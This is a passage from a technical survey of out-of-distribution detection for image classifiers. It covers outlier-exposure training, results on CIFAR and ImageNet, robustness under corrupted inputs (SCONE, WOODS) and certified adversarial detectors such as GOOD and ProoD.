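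In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OE lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points on each CIFAR dataset and by 0.6 on ImageNet-200. The drop on the CIFAR datasets is about as large as the variation between training runs. The drop on ImageNet-200 is clearer because the standard deviations are only 0.08 points for ordinary training and 0.12 for OE.

Most of the other outlier methods lose more accuracy on at least one dataset. DAL loses 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, and MixOE loses 2.1 on CIFAR-100. DOE loses 6.5 points on ImageNet-200, raising its classification error from 13.6% to 20.1%. Its standard deviation there is 3.1 points, so some runs probably lost much more accuracy than others. AOE loses 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100, and is about as accurate as ordinary training on ImageNet-200.

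Lower accuracy affects every familiar input, while better outlier detection helps only when outliers arrive. Suppose a system trained on ImageNet-200 receives 9,900 familiar images and 100 near-OOD ones. OE lowers accuracy by 0.59 points, which adds about 58 classification errors. It also lowers FPR95 from 54.82% to 52.55%. Wan and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted when 95% of ID images pass, so by their definition the detector catches about two more outliers. If their figures instead follow OpenOOD's convention, FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, and OE prevents about 225 false alarms.

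The two conventions therefore lead to very different judgments of whether OE is worth using on ImageNet-200. With the same mix of inputs on CIFAR-10, OE makes 43 more classification errors. It also lowers near-OOD FPR95 by 28 points, which means either 28 more outliers caught or about 2,800 fewer false alarms, depending on the convention.

An engineer can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the ordinary network for classification and using the OE network only to flag outliers. But running two networks of the same size roughly doubles the computation for each image.

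### Effects of the network and the score

A result from one network design may not hold for another. Wan and colleagues repeated the comparison of OE and AOE on CIFAR-100 with three designs. The table gives far-OOD AUROC.

| Network | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.41 | 86.04 |
| DenseNet | 81.84 | 82.73 |
| WideResNet | 88.92 | 89.68 |

Switching from ResNet-18 to WideResNet improves OE by 7.5 points, a larger gain than any other outlier method achieves over OE in the main comparison. AOE outperforms OE by 4.6 points with ResNet-18 but by less than one point with the other two architectures. On near-OOD inputs, OE and AOE differ by no more than 0.3 points with any of the three architectures.

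Detection also depends on the score used. With ResNet-18, scoring the OE network by energy instead of the MSP raises its far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 84.1%. AOE still does better than OE under the energy score, at 87.9%. On near-OOD inputs, switching to energy hardly changes either method's AUROC.

Wan and colleagues randomly discarded some auxiliary outliers and found that using the largest number did not necessarily give the best result.

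### Training with outliers on ImageNet-1K

OpenOOD v1.5 has no track for outlier training on ImageNet-1K, but Shen and colleagues tested it under a different protocol, fine-tuning ResNet-50 networks for four epochs with ImageNet-21K pictures as outliers. The average AUROC across plants and animals, textures and two sets of scenes was 76.7% for the MSP after ordinary training and 81.6% for OE.

Mahalanobis++, a post-hoc score based on an input's distance from the training features, reached 88.1% without using any outliers. The researchers' own method, RecOE, which compares an input's features with patterns learned from ID images and from outliers, reached 91.1%. Its advantage was on near-OOD inputs, where it scored 88.5%, compared with 81.5% for Mahalanobis++. On far-OOD inputs, RecOE was slightly worse, at 93.6% compared with 94.8%.

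Outliers this varied make it hard to keep training and test categories separate. For example, ImageNet-21K is also the source of SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD test sets.

Shen and colleagues also ran a test in which both groups came from the same source, ImageNet-1K, with 100 classes as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. RecOE's large AUROC lead on the main test didn't carry over to this one, where its AUROC fell to 80.8%, below OE's 85.8%. RecOE still did better on FPR95, which here is the share of outliers accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted, with 63.6% to OE's 69.2%.

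These experiments can't measure how much OE reduces accuracy on ImageNet-1K, because the ordinary network didn't receive the extra fine-tuning that the OE network did. The ordinary network was 68.7% accurate and the OE network was 75.9% accurate. Among the fine-tuned networks, the one trained with the energy loss was 1.7 points less accurate than the one trained with OE.

Older test sets also remain in use. For CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues include a resized version of LSUN, the kind of test set that OpenOOD v1.5 excludes. In their tests, MixOE and OE are almost equal, with average AUROCs of 97.5%. In OpenOOD's tests, MixOE trails OE by 6 points on near-OOD inputs and 4 points on far-OOD ones. The choice of test outliers could explain this discrepancy, but differences in the networks and training could also account for part of it.

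### Combining OE with weight averaging

Outlier training can also be combined with methods that change a network's weights after ordinary training. Weight averaging merges several checkpoints (versions of a network saved during training) into one network that often classifies new inputs better. Trainable weight averaging (TWA) learns how much each checkpoint should count. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend TWA to also adjust the largest component of a weight matrix separately.

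A weight matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of simpler matrices:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$$

The first term is the largest component. According to earlier research that Shinohara and Aizawa build on, it can contribute more to overconfidence on outliers than to accuracy on familiar inputs. Removing it entirely could still discard useful information, so their method learns how much of it to keep. The final weights are

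$$\theta^* = \sum_m \alpha_m \theta_m - \sum_m \beta_m r_m$$

where $\theta_m$ contains the weights of checkpoint $m$, and $r_m$ contains the largest component of each selected matrix and zeros elsewhere. For example, suppose there is one checkpoint with a single matrix that has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its largest component contains only the 3. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the 3 becomes 2.4 and the 1 stays the same.

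The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and then applied each method for another 50, with and without OE. For OE, they used 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. The table gives clean accuracy and the average AUROC over house numbers, textures and scenes, with energy as the detection score.

| Method | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE | Accuracy without OE | Accuracy with OE |
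|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.9 | 80.5 | 73.94 | 73.94 |
| TWA | 76.3 | 78.3 | 72.55 | 69.94 |
| TWA with the correction | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.04 | 72.69 |

OE improved detection with all three methods, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, so the correction and the outliers seem to help in different ways. But OE lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with TWA and 2.4 with the corrected version, far more than in the tests by Wan and colleagues. The accuracy listed for ordinary fine-tuning is identical with and without OE. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so OE's effect on accuracy in that case is uncertain.

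Shinohara and Aizawa usually apply the correction only to the last layer, which gave the best results when they compared layers using house numbers as the outliers. House numbers are also one of the three sets in the main results, so the reported gain on them may be overstated, as in the early papers that tuned on test outliers.

The gain also depends on the detection score. With a Mahalanobis score, which measures distance in feature space, the correction lowered AUROC on house numbers from TWA's 84.1% to 66.3% without OE and to 69.4% with it. The tests included no near-OOD inputs, so they don't show whether the combination helps with the outliers that are hardest to detect with OE on CIFAR-100.

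### Do auxiliary outliers help large pretrained models?

A network pretrained on a very large image collection may already represent unfamiliar objects well, so training with auxiliary outliers may improve detection less. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) studied this with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, AUROC exceeded 96% without any outlier training. It rose to 98.7% when they trained with one image from each outlier class, and to 99.5% with ten images per class.

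Those training images came from the same classes as the test outliers, which the OpenOOD protocol forbids. The experiment therefore shows that a pretrained network can learn to recognize known kinds of outlier from very few examples, but not that training on one kind helps it detect others.

Zhang and colleagues tested pretrained models without outlier training. DINOv2, trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, needed only a simple classification layer for ImageNet-1K. It detected both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs better than a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet-1K. CLIP, which matches images with text, had a clear advantage only on far-OOD inputs.

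The transformer design alone does not explain DINOv2's advantage. Two transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K were about 5 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 but showed no clear advantage in detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many post-hoc scores suit convolutional networks better, because ASH and ReAct performed much worse on transformers.

As with CLIP's earlier results on ImageNet-30, high scores may also partly reflect objects that the models saw during pretraining.

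An experiment by Shen and colleagues with their ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 suggests that outliers help more when training can change the whole network. When they froze the network and used the outliers only to learn RecOE's two feature patterns, AUROC was 88.2%, barely above the 88.1% of Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers. Training the whole network raised AUROC to 91.1% but took almost ten times as long per epoch. Freezing the network also leaves its predictions, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged.

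This ResNet-50 had far less pretraining than DINOv2 or CLIP, whose features might make outliers more or less useful. The 2026 experiments by Wan and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Shinohara and Aizawa all use convolutional networks, so they don't show whether auxiliary outliers from separate categories still improve detection in large pretrained transformers.

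## Detectors under corrupted, shifted and attacked inputs

Standard benchmarks test detectors on clean ID images and unaltered outliers. Deployed systems also receive images of familiar objects degraded by noise, fog or a dirty lens, and some receive outliers that an attacker has altered to look familiar. A reliable system therefore has to accept corrupted ID images as ID, classify them correctly, and still flag the altered outliers.

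Meeting one of these demands doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Suppose a detector accepts an image when a ten-class network's confidence is at least 70%. If the network assigns 55% to "dog" for a noisy photograph of a dog, it classifies the image correctly, but the detector rejects it. If the network assigns 90% to "cat" for another noisy photograph of a dog, the detector accepts the image with the wrong label. If the network assigned 10% to every class for every image, the detector would never accept an altered outlier, but it would also reject every photograph of a dog.

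A network that detects ordinary outliers can still miss altered ones. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 network trained with OE had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee. The network became overconfident after barely visible changes of at most 1% of the brightness range to each color value.

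### Full-spectrum results

When Zhang and colleagues added shifted images to the ID test set, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10 points. The MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD inputs and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD inputs.

AUROC is an average over ID inputs, so if a share $s$ of them are shifted, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{full}} = (1-s)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{clean}} + s\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{shifted}}$$

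If clean and shifted images were equally common, the MSP's near-OOD AUROC on the shifted images alone would be about 46%. A shifted ID image would then get a less familiar score than a near-OOD outlier more often than not.

MOS, which trains a network to sort an image first into a broad group of classes and then into a class within that group, had the smallest drop. Its near-OOD AUROC fell from 72.9% on the standard test, where it was worse than the MSP, to 66.2% on the full-spectrum test, where it was better.

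The table compares augmentations on ImageNet-1K. SHE is a post-hoc score that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through an image-processing network with distorted weights. All detection figures are AUROCs, and accuracy is measured on clean and shifted images together.

| Training | Near-OOD, MSP, standard | Near-OOD, MSP, full-spectrum | Near-OOD, SHE, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, SHE, full-spectrum | Accuracy, full-spectrum |
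|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 83.0 | 54.4 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 78.9 | 57.8 |
| PixMix | 76.9 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 77.0 | 57.3 |
| RegMixup | 77.0 | 61.3 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 55.6 |

With the MSP, every augmentation in the table raised full-spectrum AUROC, but adding shifted images to the test still lowered it by 13 to 16 points, compared with 15 for ordinary training. The gains were larger with SHE on near-OOD inputs, where AugMix gave the benchmark's best result at the time.

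PixMix can improve accuracy under shift while making detection worse. It raised full-spectrum accuracy by 2.9 points but lowered far-OOD AUROC by 6.0 points with SHE and from 83.5% to 70.0% with GradNorm, a score based on the size of the gradients in the last layer.

DINOv2 kept its advantage over a transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K in the full-spectrum tests.

Some evaluations count shifted images as unfamiliar. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2023 setup of the pytorch-ood library favored detectors that flag ImageNet-C images as OOD. A detector that reacts strongly to noise could therefore rank high in that library and low in an evaluation that counts shifted images as familiar.

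### How outlier training can reject valid images

The full-spectrum comparison above includes no OE networks. They would probably do badly, since OE made Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network less accurate on shifted images. When the labelled images are all clean, no term in the loss keeps the network confident on corrupted ones.

The harm is greater when the training outliers include shifted ID images, which can happen if an engineer collects unlabelled data from a deployed system. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and studied a mixture of 40% clean ID images, 50% ID images with added Gaussian noise, and 10% real outliers.

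OE trains the network to give a uniform prediction on every image in this mixture. The labelled training data counteract this for clean images but not for noisy ones. With house numbers as the outliers, accuracy on noisy images was 37.6% with OE, compared with 75.1% after ordinary training, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

WOODS, the earlier method for unlabelled mixtures, has a similar weakness because it minimizes the share of the mixture that it accepts. Rejecting every real outlier can lower that share by at most 10 percentage points, but rejecting every noisy ID image can lower it by up to 50, so the training objective favors rejecting the noisy ID images.

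WOODS rejects images by raising their energy, which also makes the network worse at classifying them. As in energy fine-tuning, the largest logit falls most, so the prediction becomes flatter and the network confuses classes more easily.

### SCONE: an energy margin around familiar images

Bai and colleagues address the problem with SCONE, which changes one constraint in WOODS. Both methods treat an input as unfamiliar if its energy $E(x)$ is above zero. SCONE solves

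$$\min_\theta \Pr_{\mathrm{mix}}\bigl[E(x) \le 0\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{\mathrm{ID}}\bigl[E(x) \ge \eta\bigr] \le \alpha, \quad \Pr_{\mathrm{ID}}\bigl[\hat{y}(x) \ne y\bigr] \le \tau$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class, and $\theta$ contains the network's weights. Training works as follows:

1. It raises the energy of as many images in the unlabelled mixture as possible above zero.
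2. It allows at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled ID images, set to 5%, to have an energy of $\eta$ or more. The margin $\eta$ is a negative number, such as −10.
3. It keeps the classification error on labelled ID images below a limit $\tau$. In practice, the limit applies to the classification loss and is twice the loss of the original network.

The optimization works as in WOODS, which is SCONE with $\eta = 0$.

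With no margin, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar can lie right beside the clean images, leaving noisy ones on the unfamiliar side. With $\eta = -10$, a clean image of a dog must have an energy below −10. If a noisy image of a dog has similar features, the network can't easily give it an energy above zero, so the image tends to stay on the familiar side, with a large logit for dog.

Bai and colleagues prove a version of this argument for two classes. Suppose every shifted image lies within a distance $\delta$ of an ID image of the same class in feature space. Suppose also that the difference between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that every labelled ID image meets both constraints. The network then classifies every shifted image correctly if

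$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

With $L = 2$ and $\delta = 1.5$, the margin must be below −2.19. An ID image that meets this condition has logits that differ by more than 3, and shifting the image can change that difference by at most 3.

The theorem also states that the detector accepts every shifted image, but this follows from the proof's assumption that the two logits are always $a$ and $-a$. The energy is then $-\log(e^a + e^{-a})$, which is never above −0.69, so the detector would accept every input, including outliers. The result supports SCONE's effect on classification but doesn't show that SCONE can still detect outliers.

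### SCONE's gains and costs

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with two kinds of outlier. Accuracy is measured on images with Gaussian noise, and the other columns give the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of clean ID images. All rows use the energy score.

| Training | Accuracy, house-number mixture | House numbers accepted | Accuracy, scene mixture | Scenes accepted |
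|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no mixture) | 75.1% | 35.6% | 75.1% | 40.1% |
| OE | 37.6% | 0.8% | 36.0% | 27.0% |
| Energy loss | 20.7% | 0.9% | 19.9% | 23.9% |
| WOODS | 52.8% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 30.5% |
| SCONE | 84.7% | 10.9% | 85.2% | 37.6% |

Of the methods that used the mixture, only SCONE classified noisy images better than ordinary training did. But it accepted about five times as many house numbers as WOODS did, and on scenes it detected outliers only slightly better than ordinary training. It accepted 10.2% of cropped LSUN scenes, while the ordinary network accepted 8.3%.

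Mixup is another example of how better classification under shift doesn't guarantee good detection. It raised accuracy on noisy images to 79.2%, but the network then accepted 97.3% of house-number images as familiar.

The margin $\eta$ controls the trade-off between classifying noisy images accurately and rejecting house numbers. Lowering $\eta$ from 0 to −2 raised accuracy on noisy images only from 52.8% to 58.5%, while lowering it to −10 raised accuracy to 84.7%. A margin of −20 did not improve accuracy further, but it increased the share of house numbers accepted from 10.9% to 19.0%.

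SCONE's advantage also depends on the share of shifted images in the training mixture. When the mixture contained none, SCONE and WOODS both classified about 76.5% of noisy images correctly. With 10% noisy images, SCONE's accuracy on them was 78.3%, compared with 73.7% for WOODS, but it accepted 10.6% of house numbers, compared with 1.5% for WOODS. With 90% noisy images, SCONE's accuracy rose to 86.2%, while WOODS's fell to 52.8%.

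On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SCONE classified 65.3% of noisy images correctly, compared with 44.5% for WOODS. But it also accepted 27.1% of outliers, compared with 10.5% for WOODS.

In all these experiments, the training mixture contained the same kinds of noise and outliers as the test data. That is reasonable for a system that learns from its own deployment data, but it doesn't show that SCONE generalizes to new kinds of noise or outliers. PixMix greatly improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images without using any deployment data.

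Bai and colleagues also don't report how many noisy images the detector accepts. Their plots show that the energies of noisy and clean images overlap more under SCONE than under WOODS, which suggests that SCONE accepts more noisy images. But the accuracy figures can count a noisy image as correct even if the detector would have rejected it.

### Worst-case detection: ACET, ALOE and ATOM

An attacker can pick the most misleading version of an outlier, so worst-case detection considers a whole neighborhood of images around it. For an outlier $z$, the neighborhood contains every image $z'$ in which no color value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.01$ allows changes of about 2.5 steps out of 255. The worst-case AUROC compares a random ID image $x$ with the most familiar-looking version of a random outlier:

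$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{worst}} = \Pr\Bigl(S(x) > \max_{\lVert z' - z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} S(z')\Bigr)$$

Here $S$ is a familiarity score such as the MSP. Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers estimate it from below and above. An attack finds an altered image with high confidence, but may miss a worse one. A mathematical bound gives a confidence that no image in the neighborhood can exceed, though the true maximum may be lower. The worst-case AUROC is therefore at least the guaranteed value computed from the bound and at most the value measured under attack.

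Suppose an ID image has a confidence of 0.8. An attack raises an outlier's confidence to 0.7, and the upper bound on confidence in the outlier's neighborhood is 0.9. The pair counts as correct in the attacked AUROC because 0.7 is below 0.8, but not in the guaranteed AUROC, which uses the 0.9 bound.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proposed Adversarial Confidence Enhancing Training (ACET) in 2019. At each training step, ACET searches the neighborhood of every auxiliary outlier for a version with high confidence, then trains the network to lower its confidence on that version. The outlier loss is

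$$\max_{\lVert z' - z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \log \max_y p(y \mid z')$$

DivOE uses a similar search to make its outliers more varied, whereas ACET uses it to resist attacks.

ALOE, which Chen, Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies this kind of training to ID images as well as outliers. It trains the network to classify altered ID images correctly and to give low-confidence predictions on altered outliers. This aim is broader than ACET's, but training a network to resist attacks on ID images usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered ones.

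Most random outliers lie far from the ID data, so they only loosely constrain the boundary between the two. *ATOM* (2020) selects outliers close to the boundary, as POEM later did, and combines this with adversarial training. Training then has to leave some distance between the boundary and the outliers, so that a small change to an outlier can't move it across.

These methods lower confidence only on the altered images that the training search finds. They are also difficult to test, because attacks usually follow the gradient of the confidence, and outlier training makes confidence nearly flat around outliers. The gradient can be exactly zero, and the attack then fails even if a high-confidence image exists nearby. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) used several attacks with different starting points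 and found ACET and ATOM much less robust than earlier tests had suggested.

### GOOD: bounding the confidence in a neighborhood

A proof avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how good an attack is. Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), the first training method to provide such a proof for images close to the ID data. It is unrelated to the 2025 image-generation method of the same name.

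GOOD uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. If a layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, with positive weights $W_+$ and negative weights $W_-$, the upper limit of its output is

$$\overline{x}_{\mathrm{new}} = \sigma\bigl(W_+\,\overline{x} + W_-\,\underline{x} + b\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The lower limit uses the same formula with $\overline{x}$ and $\underline{x}$ swapped. For example, suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1, and its inputs are 0.50 and 0.40. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, its output can't exceed $2 \times 0.51 - 0.39 = 0.63$ or fall below $2 \times 0.49 - 0.41 = 0.57$.

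These limits can be loose. If two units compute the same value and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. Interval propagation treats the units as independent and gives limits of −0.06 and 0.06. Such errors build up over many layers, so GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks.

At the output, GOOD bounds the difference between every pair of logits. If no difference can exceed $d$ anywhere in the neighborhood, confidence can't exceed $e^d/K$. With ten classes and $d = 0.5$, that limit is 16.5%. Training minimizes

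$$\log\bigl(d^2/2 + 1\bigr)$$

on the outliers, together with the usual classification loss on ID images. The logarithm keeps the loss manageable early in training, when the bounds are very large. At $d = 1{,}000$, the loss is 13.1.

Some auxiliary outliers look so much like ID images that forcing low confidence throughout their neighborhoods also lowers confidence on real ID images. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after they had filtered it.

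A version called GOOD$_{80}$ therefore applies the neighborhood loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds. The rest get the same loss with $\epsilon = 0$. For the chimpanzee photograph, GOOD$_{80}$ guarantees a confidence below 22.7% for every image in the neighborhood.

### ProoD: a certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD requires the whole classifier to be simple enough for interval bounds. ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, separates the two jobs. A small binary network estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is ID, and an ordinary classifier estimates the class probabilities $p(y \mid x, \mathrm{ID})$. ProoD combines them as

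$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\, p(y \mid x, \mathrm{ID}) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

This is the same blend of class probabilities and a uniform prediction that an ideal OE network would learn. Since no class probability exceeds 1, the combined confidence is at most $\frac{K-1}{K}q(x) + \frac{1}{K}$. With ten classes, if $q$ can't exceed 0.2 anywhere in an outlier's neighborhood, the confidence there can't exceed 28%, even if an attack makes the ordinary classifier completely certain.

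Training has two stages. In the first, the binary network learns to separate ID images from outliers. The loss on outliers uses the upper interval bound on the network's output instead of the output itself. This needs one bound per outlier, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of logits, or 10,000 with 100 classes. In the second stage, the binary network stays fixed while the classifier trains with the OE loss on the combined prediction.

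The binary network alone is a weak detector and often assigns a low $q$ even to ID images. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to its output before the logistic function, which multiplies the odds that an input is ID by $e^\Delta$. They used $\Delta = 3$ for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the odds by about 20. In the previous example, this raises the limit on $q$ from 0.2 to 0.83 and the limit on confidence from 28% to 85%. A larger $\Delta$ improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. If $\Delta$ were learned freely during training, it would become very large, and the result would be a plain OE network.

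ProoD also guarantees against high confidence on inputs far from all training data. Multiplying an image by ever larger numbers makes most standard networks approach 100% confidence. ProoD prevents this by giving its binary network only negative weights in the last layer, where all incoming features are zero or positive. As the features grow, $q$ falls toward zero and the combined prediction approaches uniform. This guarantee probably matters little for ordinary images, because their brightness has a fixed range.

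### Accuracy, ordinary detection and worst-case detection

Meinke and colleagues compared these methods with house numbers as the test outliers and $\epsilon = 0.01$. They trained every outlier method on OpenImages photographs. The "Guaranteed" figure is zero for methods without a useful bound. All figures are percentages, and the detection columns give AUROC.

| ID dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary | Attacked | Guaranteed |
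|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, OE | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | 93.4 | 99.3 | 4.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ATOM | 93.6 | 94.4 | 24.1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD$_{80}$ | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 77.4 | 81.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, OE | 77.3 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ACET | 73.0 | 97.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
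| CIFAR-100, ATOM | 68.3 | 91.1 | 67.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ProoD | 77.2 | 91.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 |

OE improves ordinary detection but offers no protection against these alterations. On CIFAR-10, ProoD matches OE's accuracy and ordinary detection and adds a guarantee. GOOD$_{80}$ is about 8 points less accurate, partly because it needs a simpler classifier. Its worst-case AUROC is between 43.4% and 76.8%, so it may resist attacks better than ProoD. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

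ProoD's AUROC under attack is almost equal to its guaranteed AUROC, so neither a stronger attack nor a better proof could change these figures much. But the guaranteed AUROC is only slightly above 50% on CIFAR-10 and far below it on CIFAR-100. A detector that ignored the image and assigned scores at random would get about 50% even under attack.

ATOM resisted attacks much better on CIFAR-100 but lost 9 points of accuracy. Meinke and colleagues also found that some training runs of ACET and ATOM produced almost no robustness. A stronger attack might lower ATOM's 67.0% further.

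ProoD did better on larger pictures. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine types of animal, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% with flowers as outliers and 67.4% with aircraft. Its accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 97.1% for OE, and both had an ordinary AUROC of 96.9% on flowers.

### What the guarantees cover

A high guaranteed AUROC doesn't ensure protection at the threshold an engineer would use. Meinke and colleagues found that no method, including ProoD, gave a useful guarantee for FPR95.

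The size of the alteration also matters. Many attack studies allow changes of up to 8/255, about three times as large as $\epsilon = 0.01$. ProoD still has some guarantees at that size, but according to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), certified detectors can't compete with adversarially trained ones there.

The bounds cover only small, separate changes to color values, not rotations, large pasted patches or changes in lighting. They also don't cover ID images, which an attacker can alter so that the network misclassifies or rejects them. PixMix offers little help against such attacks either.

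A bound for one outlier also doesn't extend to others of the same kind. Two photographs of chimpanzees usually differ by far more than 0.01 in most color values, so a low bound around one doesn't apply to the other. An engineer can compute a bound for any new picture, but it may be too high to be useful. ProoD's bounds were informative in experiments on house numbers, flowers and aircraft absent from its training outliers, but the proof doesn't guarantee informative bounds for every unfamiliar input.
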